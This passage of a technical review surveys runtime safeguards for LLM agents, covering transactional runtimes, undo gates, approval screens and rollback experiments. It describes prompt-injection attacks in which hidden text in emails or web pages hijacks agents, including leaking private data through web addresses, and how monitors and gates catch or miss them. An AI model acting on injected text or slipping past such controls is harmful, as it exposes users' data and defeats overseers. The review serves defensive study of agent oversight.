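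For strong models, software that checks before a retry adds little. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* reported that such software greatly reduced duplicates, but its comparison agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Li tested a similar wrapper on agents that were free to check for themselves. With the wrapper, the share of tasks completed without duplicates went from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol and from 59% to 62% for the weaker MAI-Code 1.1 Flash.

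A better model is not enough when the evidence doesn't exist yet, or when nothing prompts the agent to look for it. While a request is still in flight, a model can at best stop or ask. GPT-6 Astra did this more often than the other models and created fewer duplicates, so a business with staff to answer such questions will benefit from a more careful model. If the agent has to finish without help, the service must accept idempotency keys or publish a limit on how long requests can be delayed. When a request is delivered twice, even a careful model gets no sign that it should check for a duplicate.

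Good behaviour in a single decision may not last through a whole task. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 128 isolated decisions about an uncertain call, and each time it left the matter unresolved instead of retrying. In Li's longer episodes, the same model duplicated 65% of the requests in flight. The prompts and settings differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but isolated decisions about timeouts seem to be a poor guide to how an agent will act when it has 40 calls available.

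A model can also fail to use the information that the interface supplies. Liu and colleagues gave three models a timed-out call, its valid key and a full explanation of how keys worked. They then added a second, invalid key and varied only its label. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the right key in all 40 decisions under every label. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the invalid key 11 times and left the call unresolved 19 times. A runtime that attaches the key itself avoids this risk, and an effect report should leave out identifiers that the agent doesn't need.

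Safety software can also make a good model less careful. Li's guard sent agents a message saying it would verify before any identical retry, but its lookup also missed requests in flight. With the guard in place, GPT-6 Sol asked the colleague in 3% of the episodes with such requests, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests that a runtime should either attach keys silently or report that an outcome is unknown without saying it will resolve it.

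## Runtime checks tested on benchmark tasks

Several groups have built runtimes that check a model's actions against declared or recorded effects, rather than relying on the model to act carefully. Most have tested their runtimes on benchmark tasks. Some runtimes check each call before it runs, some wait until a whole task is ready to take effect, and the earliest one checks only after the effect has happened.

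### GoEX: act first, undo later

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that performs it. Their runtime therefore lets the model act, shows the user what happened and offers an undo. For each new kind of call, the language model writes a reverse call and the runtime stores whether the reversal worked, on the principle that the model may "be wrong at most once". For databases and files, the runtime can first try the action and its reversal in an isolated container, using a minimal test database that the model generates or a copy of the folder.

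Some actions, such as sending email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage by restricting which credentials are available. For example, a request that mentions only Slack, a workplace messaging service, does not give access to the user's bank account.

Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no benchmark results. One of their examples of undo is deleting a Slack message, which doesn't help if someone has already read it. Even one wrong reversal is also unacceptable if it destroys the only copy of a customer's records. Most of the 2026 systems run the check before the action takes effect.

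### Cordon: one transaction for a whole task

Cordon, the runtime built by Chen and colleagues, treats a whole task as one transaction, even if the task takes several turns and retries. It intercepts each tool call just before dispatch, when the arguments are known but nothing has changed yet. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon rejects the call or logs it as a breach of the boundary.

Cordon keeps the agent's local changes in a *shadow copy* that only the agent sees. When the agent writes or deletes a file, only this copy changes, and the agent's later reads come from it. To run a shell command, Cordon copies the working folder, applies the agent's changes so far and runs the command there, normally without network access. It then checks which files changed, which catches writes that are not obvious from the command.

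Messages, network requests and other outward effects go into an *outbox*. Each entry records the destination, contents, approval status and an idempotency key.

Cordon also builds a *lineage graph*. It gives every tool result an identifier, and when the agent uses one result to produce another result, a file change or a message, Cordon links the two. Cordon takes these links from the tool calls, not from the model's explanation of its actions.

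Take the earlier example of the outage investigation, in which the logs contain a secret access key. The agent makes four calls:

| Call | Judged alone | Cordon's record |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Necessary | Result 1, which contains a secret |
| Summarize the failures | Routine | Result 2, derived from result 1 |
| Write a note on how to fix the problem | Ordinary file edit | Change in the shadow copy, derived from result 2 |
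| Notify colleagues on Slack | Expected | Message in the outbox, derived from result 2 |

The graph now contains a path from the secret to an outside service:

```
logs with access key  ->  summary  ->  Slack message (held)
```

If the agent isn't authorized to send such material to that channel, Cordon cancels the message and discards the note before any colleague sees either.

The path remains even if the message encodes or rewords the key. But it shows only that the message came from the logs, not that the message contains the key. A harmless summary of the same logs would leave the same path, so Cordon seems likely to stop or query the summary too.

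The path from a secret to an outside destination is the subject of the first of nine conditions for committing a task:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Secrets | No path leads from a secret to an unauthorized destination |
| 2. Untrusted input | Untrusted content does not lead to a sensitive local change without validation |
| 3. No early release | Outward effects stay in the outbox until the task commits |
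| 4. Rollback | Cordon can restore every local change if the task aborts |
| 5. Complete coverage | Every call with effects is part of the transaction, or the log shows it as a breach |
| 6. Limited authority | The agent stays within the purpose, resources, destinations and time it was given |
| 7. Lineage | Links survive summaries, encoding and other transformations |
| 8. Specific approval | Each approval covers one object, action, destination and period |
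| 9. Audit | Decisions, approvals, releases and recoveries leave a lasting record |

If the task meets the conditions, Cordon writes a *manifest*, a list of the staged changes and held effects. It then copies the local changes into the real workspace and separately releases the outbox. A crash can interrupt this at any point, and the right response depends on how far the task had got:

| State at the crash | Recovery |
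|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that a command ran | Abort |
| Commands partly run | Ask a person to review |
| Checking the conditions | Check them again |
| Manifest written, changes not yet complete | Finish if the staged files still match the manifest; otherwise roll back |
| Outward effect still in the outbox | Keep it pending |
| Outward effect already sent | Do not resend without evidence that the first attempt failed; otherwise leave it for audit or compensation |

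### Cordon's results and costs

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each end in a harmful effect. They combined five kinds of risk with nine kinds of existing defence, including prompt guards, sandboxes, output filters and monitors that review a run afterwards. They compared Cordon with their own adapted versions of these defences.

| | Stopped before commit | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
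|---|---|---|---|
| Plain execution | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapted existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, an agent working on a checkout fault reads a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command, which adds a line to the settings for remote login. This change can't be inferred from the request, but it appears in Cordon's shadow copy. In another workflow, a cleanup command stays inside the folder it may use but deletes far more files than the policy allows. A sandbox permits the command because it stays inside that folder, while Cordon can count the staged deletions.

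The perfect score should be discounted somewhat because Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the risks that Cordon models and ran only one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also tested each existing defence alone, on just five workflows, so the 14 successes don't show how well a business would do with several defences at once.

Results on ordinary tasks suggest that Cordon didn't stop all 45 harmful workflows simply by refusing every action. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent succeeded in 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line work, the agent succeeded in every task with or without Cordon. A harder test would pair each harmful workflow with a similar harmless one, such as a Slack message based on the same logs but without the key.

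In the harmful workflows, tasks took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the tester granted every approval. When the tester rejected the risky transactions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner. Token use fell by about a quarter in both cases, but a reduction from cutting harmful runs short would probably not appear in ordinary work. Cordon's checks and bookkeeping took 22% to 23% of the running time, excluding time spent waiting for approval.

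The shadow copy also makes local rollback fast. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, discarding the staged changes took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume every time. Resetting the folder with Git left a median of 73 differences, and no task could resume. Also deleting untracked files let 12 of the 15 tasks resume, but did not restore changed file permissions.

### Atomix: when an effect may leave

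*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the further problem that several agents may be working on the same resources. Its runtime, also called Atomix, needs a short adapter for each tool. The adapter names the resources that a call reads or changes, supplies an idempotency key and assigns an effect class.

In the Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The reservations can be cancelled, so they go through immediately. The email can't be unsent, so Atomix holds it and tells the agent it is queued. Once all the calls have returned, Atomix *seals* the transaction, which means the transaction accepts no more effects. Atomix commits the transaction only when no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

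Mohammadi and colleagues tested the hold on 500 workflows that tried to send a message and then had to abort. Saga-style compensation let 400 messages out, restarting from a checkpoint let out 200, and Atomix let out none. Atomix also delivered all 500 messages in a matching set of valid workflows. Two older transaction methods did equally well after the researchers wrote special code for the email tool.

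The advantage was smaller for ordinary recovery. On τ-bench tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at every call, agents using Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for agents that restarted from a checkpoint and at most 2 for the other methods. The test used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and a deliberately extreme fault rate.

Atomix depends heavily on accurate declarations of effects and resources. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave the email tool the wrong effect class, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. Declaring too many resources only slows the agents down, but declaring too few caused 66 violations in 200 trials of another test. Atomix also does not check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 deliberately invalid actions, but it committed none after the researchers added a content check before commit.

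Before committing, Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed, and aborts and retries if it has. This can interrupt safe work. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent about to publish a data snapshot. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes it unfit to publish. A check that compares only version numbers treats both changes alike, so the record also needs to include the property the action depends on.

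### POLAR: finding a way back before each call

POLAR, the gate built by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo a call before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

| Tier | Relation | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the effect exactly | w |
| T2 | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if it holds, otherwise 0 |
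| T3 | Another tool compensates, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The effect reaches someone or something outside | 0 |

Here *w* is the author's confidence in the entry and *loss* represents costs such as a cancellation fee, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls already made, then searches for a sequence of undo steps. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. The gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

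Suppose undoing a proposed change takes two steps. The first is a T2 step with a confidence of 0.95, and its condition holds. The second is a T3 step with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2:

```
step 1:   0.95
step 2:   0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72
score:    min(0.95, 0.72) = 0.72
result:   0.72 < 0.80, so refuse
```

If the author had put the loss at 0.1, the second step would have scored 0.81 and the call would have gone ahead. In the tests, 105 of the 979 undo sequences that passed the gate scored exactly 0.81. In a separate log of airline decisions, 37% had an undo sequence that met the 0.80 threshold, but only 18% had one that met 0.85.

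The gate does not run the undo sequence or simulate the state after the call, so Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis that a person can inspect, not as proof that recovery will work.

POLAR was tested with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The table shows the change in average task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, when the gate was on. Each figure is based on 150 attempted runs with the gate on and 150 with it off, excluding runs that ended in errors.

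| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations, mostly on airline tasks with weaker models. It fell in five of the six combinations that used the two strongest models, and their reward on retail tasks fell by more than half.

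Even in the airline test, the search for an undo sequence may have contributed little to the gains. Kang and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B airline test with only T1 relations available. The airline's tools have no T1 relations, so this version refused nearly every call that would change anything. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent's changes may be wrong so often that blocking nearly all of them helps.

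### Why task reward does not measure prevented harm

Task reward measures whether a run ended the way the benchmark required, so it may not reflect harm that the gate prevented. Suppose a customer asks to cancel one booking and the agent tries to cancel another. If the gate refuses, it saves the second booking, but the one the customer wanted to cancel is still not cancelled. The run fails with or without the gate, so the reward is the same.

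Reward can also fall when the gate blocks harmless actions. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because these have effects outside the shop's system. With GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 attempted returns. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants the return to go through, even if the agent cannot reverse it.

The 1,745 blocked decisions aren't labeled as harmful, unauthorized or legitimate, so the count doesn't measure prevented harm. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for consent instead of refusing the call, which seems better suited to returns, but they withheld its results because their surviving records conflicted.

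### The session guard replay

Waghmare and Sufi came closer to measuring prevented harm. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, through several rules and counted where each rule would have paused the agent for approval. The runs came from τ²-bench and from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text hidden in emails or web pages tries to hijack the agent. Of these runs, 949 contained such an attack and 1,209 were harmless.

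The attack reached its goal in 47 runs. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible.

| Rule for requesting approval | Harmful actions flagged, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write (read/write rule) | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

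Once the agent has read data, the session guard treats any call that could send data out as irreversible. It flagged 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule but also led to nine more requests.

All 11 depend on how the guard treats visits to web pages. An agent that fetches a page to read it also sends the page's address to a server, and a hijacked agent can put private data in that address. The main version of the guard therefore treats web visits as possible data leaks. If it treats them as ordinary reads, it flags the same number of harmful actions as the read/write rule. Treating visits as possible leaks seems right for an agent that handles private data, but the gain comes from a single decision about one kind of tool and may not carry over to other attacks.

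A replay also can't show what would have happened after a pause. The person might have approved the action, or the agent might have tried another route. Both rules would also interrupt the user often. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an approval request under the session guard, and 118 under the read/write rule.

In this replay, saving copies removed only one approval request from the harmless runs. An action that can be undone from a saved copy needs no advance approval, but the copies covered only edits to private files, and few of the recorded actions were such edits.

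### Checking the tool's own code

The systems so far rely on people to describe tools correctly. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, derive the description from the tool's code instead. Their software follows every path through the code and lists the kinds of effect it could have. For a tool that claims only to write a file but also sends usage statistics over the network, the list would be:

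```
path     ->  may affect a file write
content  ->  may affect a file write
content  ->  may affect a network write
```

This reveals the undisclosed network traffic before anyone uses the tool. It does not show which file a call will write to, because that depends on the arguments. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives the rules for the current call, such as "write only inside this project". The software then checks that the developer has wrapped every effect and that the code can't alter the rules.

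Adam and colleagues tested their prototype on three coding scenarios, each in a harmless and a harmful version. In one, the agent publishes a project that contains a settings file, which holds a secret key only in the harmful version. The prototype made the right decision in all six cases. Code analysis without the sandboxes got five right, and a sandbox with one fixed policy got three.

Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and the researchers supplied the correct policy for each. The analysis works only on tools written in Rust, a programming language that makes such checks easier. It can't follow effects into shell commands, databases or web services. If a violation appears late in a task, the earlier effects remain, so Adam and colleagues suggest adding transactions.

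### What each system can and cannot see

| System | What it records | When it decides | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEX | Actions, their reversals and whether the reversals worked | After the effect | Whether someone has already acted on the effect |
| Cordon | Links between results, staged changes and held effects | Before the whole task commits | Effects inside tools it does not control |
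| Atomix | Resources read or changed, and effect classes | When a group of calls is complete and earlier work has finished | Errors in the adapters; whether an action makes sense |
| POLAR | Current facts and known ways to undo each tool | Before each call | Whether the user wants the effect; whether the undo works |
| Session guard | Whether the agent has read data | Before each call | Whether the outgoing data is private |
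| Prototype of Adam and colleagues | Effects possible in the tool's code | Before the call, and again inside the tool | Effects in other services |

Suppose the billing agent proposes to delete Ms Okafor's records, which have no backup, while her refund is pending. POLAR would block the deletion, but only because the records can't be restored, and it would do the same if the refund had completed. Atomix would hold the deletion until the rest of its transaction was ready, then allow it. Its check before commit could catch the problem if a developer wrote a rule about pending refunds and the record included them. A system that tracks only reversibility, or only data flow, doesn't record that the business may still need her address.

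### Approval requests and lost usefulness

When a gate can't determine whether to allow a call, it can refuse the call or ask a person. Refusing makes the agent less useful, as POLAR's retail results show. Asking takes up the person's attention and helps only if they answer correctly.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the wording of a request affects that answer. In the main example, the user has allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The file name and recipient look fine, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier.

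The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| Information on the screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| User's instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
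| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply supplying the record. Stating the consequence may have added another 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. With the best screen, people still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they also turned down more of the harmless ones.

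If reviewers refused actions at the rates in this study, the session guard's 29 flagged actions would lead to about 13 refusals with short descriptions and 22 with stated consequences. The simpler read/write rule flagged 18 actions, which would lead to about 14 refusals if its requests stated the consequences. So the simpler rule with stated consequences might protect about as well as the session guard with short descriptions. This is only a rough calculation, since the tasks and attacks differed.

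The session guard would make an average of 1.57 requests per harmless run. At 33 seconds each, these would take about 52 seconds of a person's attention per run.

People outside a study are likely to be less careful. The volunteers knew that their task was to judge requests, and half of the requests were harmful. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read approval requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information.

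A history of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts an action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to avoid delays. If an approval gate stops prompting for an action because the user has often approved it, approvals given out of fatigue could become a permanent permission. The study recommends that each request show whether the action is recoverable, and an effect declaration could supply that information.

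Asking for approval less often would also help, provided the remaining requests cover the actions that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a design that completed all 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 requests per task. The session guard would have averaged 0.88 on AgentDojo's harmless runs. However, the study used simulated approvers, and its ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about how quickly people tire.

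Another option is to make "Always Allow" safer. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which each "Always Allow" permission covers only actions within a specific limit, instead of everything the tool can do. A user tired of approving small refunds could then allow refunds up to a set amount, and the gate would still require approval for larger ones.

A gate can also block every violation it detects without asking a person. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a monitor that tracks which files came from which other files. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, blocking reduced the share of runs with harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of harmless work. The monitor also blocked any action for which its record was incomplete, so gaps in the record made the agent less useful. Automatic blocking seems the better choice when the user's instructions are explicit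 and the record is complete, because people can then give more attention to requests that depend on what the user wants.

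## Tests of recovery: whether declared undo actions restore the earlier state

Many of the checks described so far allow a call because a record lists a way to undo it, but few of them run the undo. Waghmare and Sufi made a change, ran the undo and compared the result with the earlier state. They used small synthetic files, databases and web forms chosen to probe particular claims, so their results show how an undo can fail but not how often it does.

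### Undoing an edit after a colleague has changed the file

The file tests used four versions of a text file that differed only in character set and line endings. An agent's edit changed the file, and in some tests a second writer, here called a colleague, then changed it too. Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways to undo the agent's edit:

- Restore the whole saved copy.
- Restore the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
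- Run a *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's change.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Deferred | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
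| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Deferred | Deferred |

All four files gave the same result in every cell. "Deferred" means the software left the file unchanged, with both edits in place, for someone to resolve.

Restoring the whole copy brought back the original bytes every time, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that checked only for those bytes. But it also erased the colleague's legitimate work, which nobody had asked to undo. Once someone else has edited the file, no undo can both return it to its starting state and preserve the later work.

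The colleague's edit always finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover a colleague who saves the file while the undo is running.

### Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six unmodified tools for Git and SQLite. They tried 16 scenarios with two versions of the text in each, and a full repeat gave identical results. Seven of the scenarios show the main patterns:

| Change | Undo | Starting state restored? | Later work kept? |
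|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit | Soft reset | Yes | No later work |
| Git commit during a pending merge | Soft reset | No | No later work |
| Git commit, then a colleague's commit | Soft reset by one commit | No | No |
| New table | Drop the table | Yes | No later work |
| New table with automatic numbering | Drop the table | No | No later work |
| New table, then a colleague adds a row | Drop the table | Yes | No |
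| Changed row, then a colleague changes another row | Write the old value back | No | Yes |

A *soft reset* moves a Git branch back to an earlier commit without changing the files. This successfully undid an ordinary commit. During a pending merge, Git also keeps marker files that identify the other line of work. After the reset, the branch and files matched their earlier state, but the markers were missing, so the next commit would not be recorded as a merge.

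When a colleague had committed after the agent, undoing by going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file remained on disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest deferred the undo, so both commits stayed on the branch.

In SQLite, dropping a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty internal table that keeps count. Most businesses would accept this minor residue, but it makes creating the table compensable rather than strictly reversible.

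The last two rows of the table matter more to anyone writing such tests, because they show that comparing only the starting and final states can give the wrong result. Dropping the database table after a colleague had added a row destroyed that row but returned the database exactly to its starting state, so the test would pass this harmful undo. Writing the old value back removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's, but the database then differed from its starting state, so the test would fail this good undo.

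The successful undo depended on a condition. SQLite's own ROLLBACK command was no use, because the tool had already committed its change before it returned. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. Applied to a change of postal address, the command would look like this:

```
UPDATE customers SET address = '4 Mill Lane'
WHERE id = 2208 AND address = '9 Hill Road'
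```

If a colleague has corrected the address again since the agent's change, the undo command's condition matches no rows and the correction stays in place. Checking and writing in a single database command also seems safer than checking first and writing afterwards.

### Closed browser tabs

An agent that closes a browser tab may discard a half-written draft. Waghmare and Sufi entered two drafts into each of five versions of a web form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function.

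| Form | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box saved for the session | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box saved on the computer at every change | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box saved after the first edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty |

Opening the page's address afresh did worse. In all three browsers, it restored only the text that the page itself had saved on the computer. Restarting Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile gave the same result for the text boxes.

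The browsers may not fully explain these differences, since Safari ran on an ordinary desktop and the other two ran without a visible window. But a single label for "close tab" would be wrong for some of these forms. For the Safari form that returned only the first edit, a test that checked only whether some text had come back would have passed, even though the end of the draft was missing.

### Whether agents carry out an undo that exists

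A working undo helps only if the agent uses it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected errors that agents made in simulated tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. They saved the state just after each of 129 errors and looked for a way to fix each one before testing any agent. They found fixes for 57 errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed.

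Twelve models, most of them open models well behind the frontier, then resumed from the saved states. Across all the errors, they made a correction in only 2% of runs without help, and still only 2% when told which action had been wrong. Giving them a repair plan, which described what the action had changed and included a tested way to undo it where one existed, raised the rate to 11%. This is some of the best evidence for storing the undo action itself in an effect record, because knowing where the mistake was rarely led to a repair.

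The rate stayed low partly because many of the errors had no known fix. But of the 57 that did have one, 12 were never corrected by any model. In one set of tasks, 84 runs with a plan corrected the error, but 13 of them later undid the correction.

Much of this did not show up in task scores. In simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original task's test had left the error in place, including duplicate payments. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 of the original runs state by state. In nine, a fix was possible just before the wrong action but impossible just after it, so only a check before the call could have helped.

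### When an agent's memory goes back and the world does not

Many runtimes can save a checkpoint and return to it after a crash or a bad decision. Ding and colleagues distinguish between rolling back a stored fact, a half-finished workflow and an outside effect such as a payment, and they consider the last the rarest capability. An agent's memory can therefore go back further than the world does, as in the earlier example of the email to Ms Okafor:

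| Time | Agent state | World state |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Runtime saves a checkpoint | No email sent |
| 14:05 | Agent emails Ms Okafor about her refund | She has one email |
| 14:10 | Agent damages a file, and the runtime restores the 14:00 checkpoint | She still has the email |
| 14:12 | Agent finds no sign of an email and sends one | She has two emails |

The agent's decision at 14:12 is reasonable given its conversation. An idempotency key might not prevent the duplicate either. If the runtime stored the key only in the conversation, the rollback erased it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a restored agent may write a slightly different request, which the service treats as new.

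The runtime can also repeat an effect without any new decision by the model. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks for building agents, using fixed programs in place of language models and counting effects outside the framework. LangGraph did not repeat completed tasks when a run paused for a person's answer, but after a crash it reran a completed task even though it had saved the result. A restored CrewAI run also repeated completed work, contrary to CrewAI's documentation. CrewAI's state looked correct afterwards, and only the outside count showed the duplicate.

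Approvals had similar problems. When Khan answered "yes" at a LangGraph checkpoint, then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no", the framework applied the "yes" again. When several processes resumed one waiting approval at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action. In Khan's fix for the second problem, the first process claims the approval in a shared store and the others are refused.

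Such failures are why the effect log should be kept out of any rollback, and *ACRFence* (2026) proposes one way to keep irreversible effects on record across restarts. Even a log that survives contains only the information available to the runtime. Sah and colleagues tested an agent-side journal that could not query the outside services. When replies were lost, it led to duplicates in 51.7% of trials, compared with 53.3% for plain retries.

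### Three ways to divide what goes back from what stays

Three systems from 2026 restore an earlier state while keeping some knowledge of what happened after it:

| System | What goes back | What stays on record | Effects on outside services |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Conversation and workspace files | A note about the failed attempt | Remain in place |
| Planarian | Files, running programs and supported changes to outside services | The conversation and the results of earlier attempts | Compensated, or refused in advance |
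| Rollback-Induced Reflection | Task environment and conversation | The goal, lessons and history of attempts | Go back only if the environment can restore them |

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the conversation and the workspace together each time the model is about to act. A stuck agent can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note for its restored self. The runtime then restores both and adds the note to the conversation. The runtime reads the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them, so their outside effects do not repeat.

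In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of images, six of which were deliberately damaged test files. A wrong setting overwrote the six with valid images. An agent that could only continue from that point made new damaged files. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents differed from the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals each time but lost its finished repairs. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the mistake, which restored the original files and kept the repairs.

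On 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, by now an older model, agents succeeded 62.2% of the time by carrying on, 78.0% by restarting with notes and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Removing one part of the system at a time gave these results:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation stays, files go back | 65.9% |
| Both go back, no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation goes back, files stay | 43.9% |

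The last version did worse than never going back. The agent lost its memory of changes that were still in the files, the same problem as with the forgotten email.

Zhuang and colleagues state that a rewind does not undo network requests or calls to outside services. If the billing agent emailed Ms Okafor after the checkpoint, the restored agent would have no record of the email unless the note mentioned it. The note is a weak safeguard because the model writes it. The runtime could add a list of outside effects from its own log.

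*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the checkpoint to outside services. Its software sits between the agent and the service and rejects any call it cannot make compensable. The prototype handles databases. For each change, it saves the old rows, runs the change and records which rows were affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, it applies the compensating actions in reverse order and restores the local files and programs. It keeps the full conversation history and adds a notice of the rollback, so the agent can still see what it did.

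This approach increased running time by 3% on 50 database tasks and 1% on nine system administration tasks. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much as one that could not. These results measure speed and usefulness, not whether the database was restored correctly. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the data the agent uses. In a shared database, writing the old rows back could erase someone else's later change, as restoring a whole file did.

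*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses what an agent should still believe after a rollback. Its method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, keeps a memory outside the checkpoints that holds the goal, knowledge about the environment, a history of past attempts and the reason the last one failed. The memory leaves out the current state, which comes from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an undone action, the agent should treat it as history and check it again.

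With the DeepSeek-V3 model, the method raised average success on three benchmarks to 69.4%, compared with 62.9% for the best alternative. It succeeded in 76.8% of simulated science tasks, compared with 70.5% when it kept the lessons without restoring the state and 69.4% when it restored the state without keeping the lessons.

For real tools, the rule about old observations needs an addition, because some effects remain after a rollback. "The draft folder exists" may no longer be true, but "Ms Okafor has the email" still is. The runtime should therefore mark each effect since the checkpoint as restored, compensated or still in force, and put the ones still in force back into the conversation. All three systems were mainly tested on state they could restore, so their results provide little evidence of how well an agent would handle an email that has already been sent.

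### What a "reversible" entry needs

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command is not enough to let an agent act without approval. For the earlier change to Ms Okafor's postal address, an entry that justified the label "reversible" might read:

```
effect:        customer 2208, address: 4 Mill Lane -> 9 Hill Road
saved state:   old address, copy 88, read back at 14:02
authority:     billing agent may write this field
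undo path:     write the old address back; last tested 3 June
later work:    only if the address is still 9 Hill Road; otherwise ask
expires:       30 June, when copy 88 is deleted
outsiders:     none so far; printing company gets addresses on 28 June
otherwise:     treat as hard to recover
```

The saved state, the authority to restore it and the line about outsiders match the three requirements for exact restoration given earlier. In the Git test, a complete saved state would have included the merge markers as well as the files.

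An undo action needs to be tested under the conditions in which the agent will use it. Soft reset passed for an ordinary commit but failed during a merge, so testing only the ordinary commit would have made it look more reliable than it is.

The capture rule described earlier lacks the condition on later work. The file and database tests show why a saved copy and a way to restore it aren't enough.

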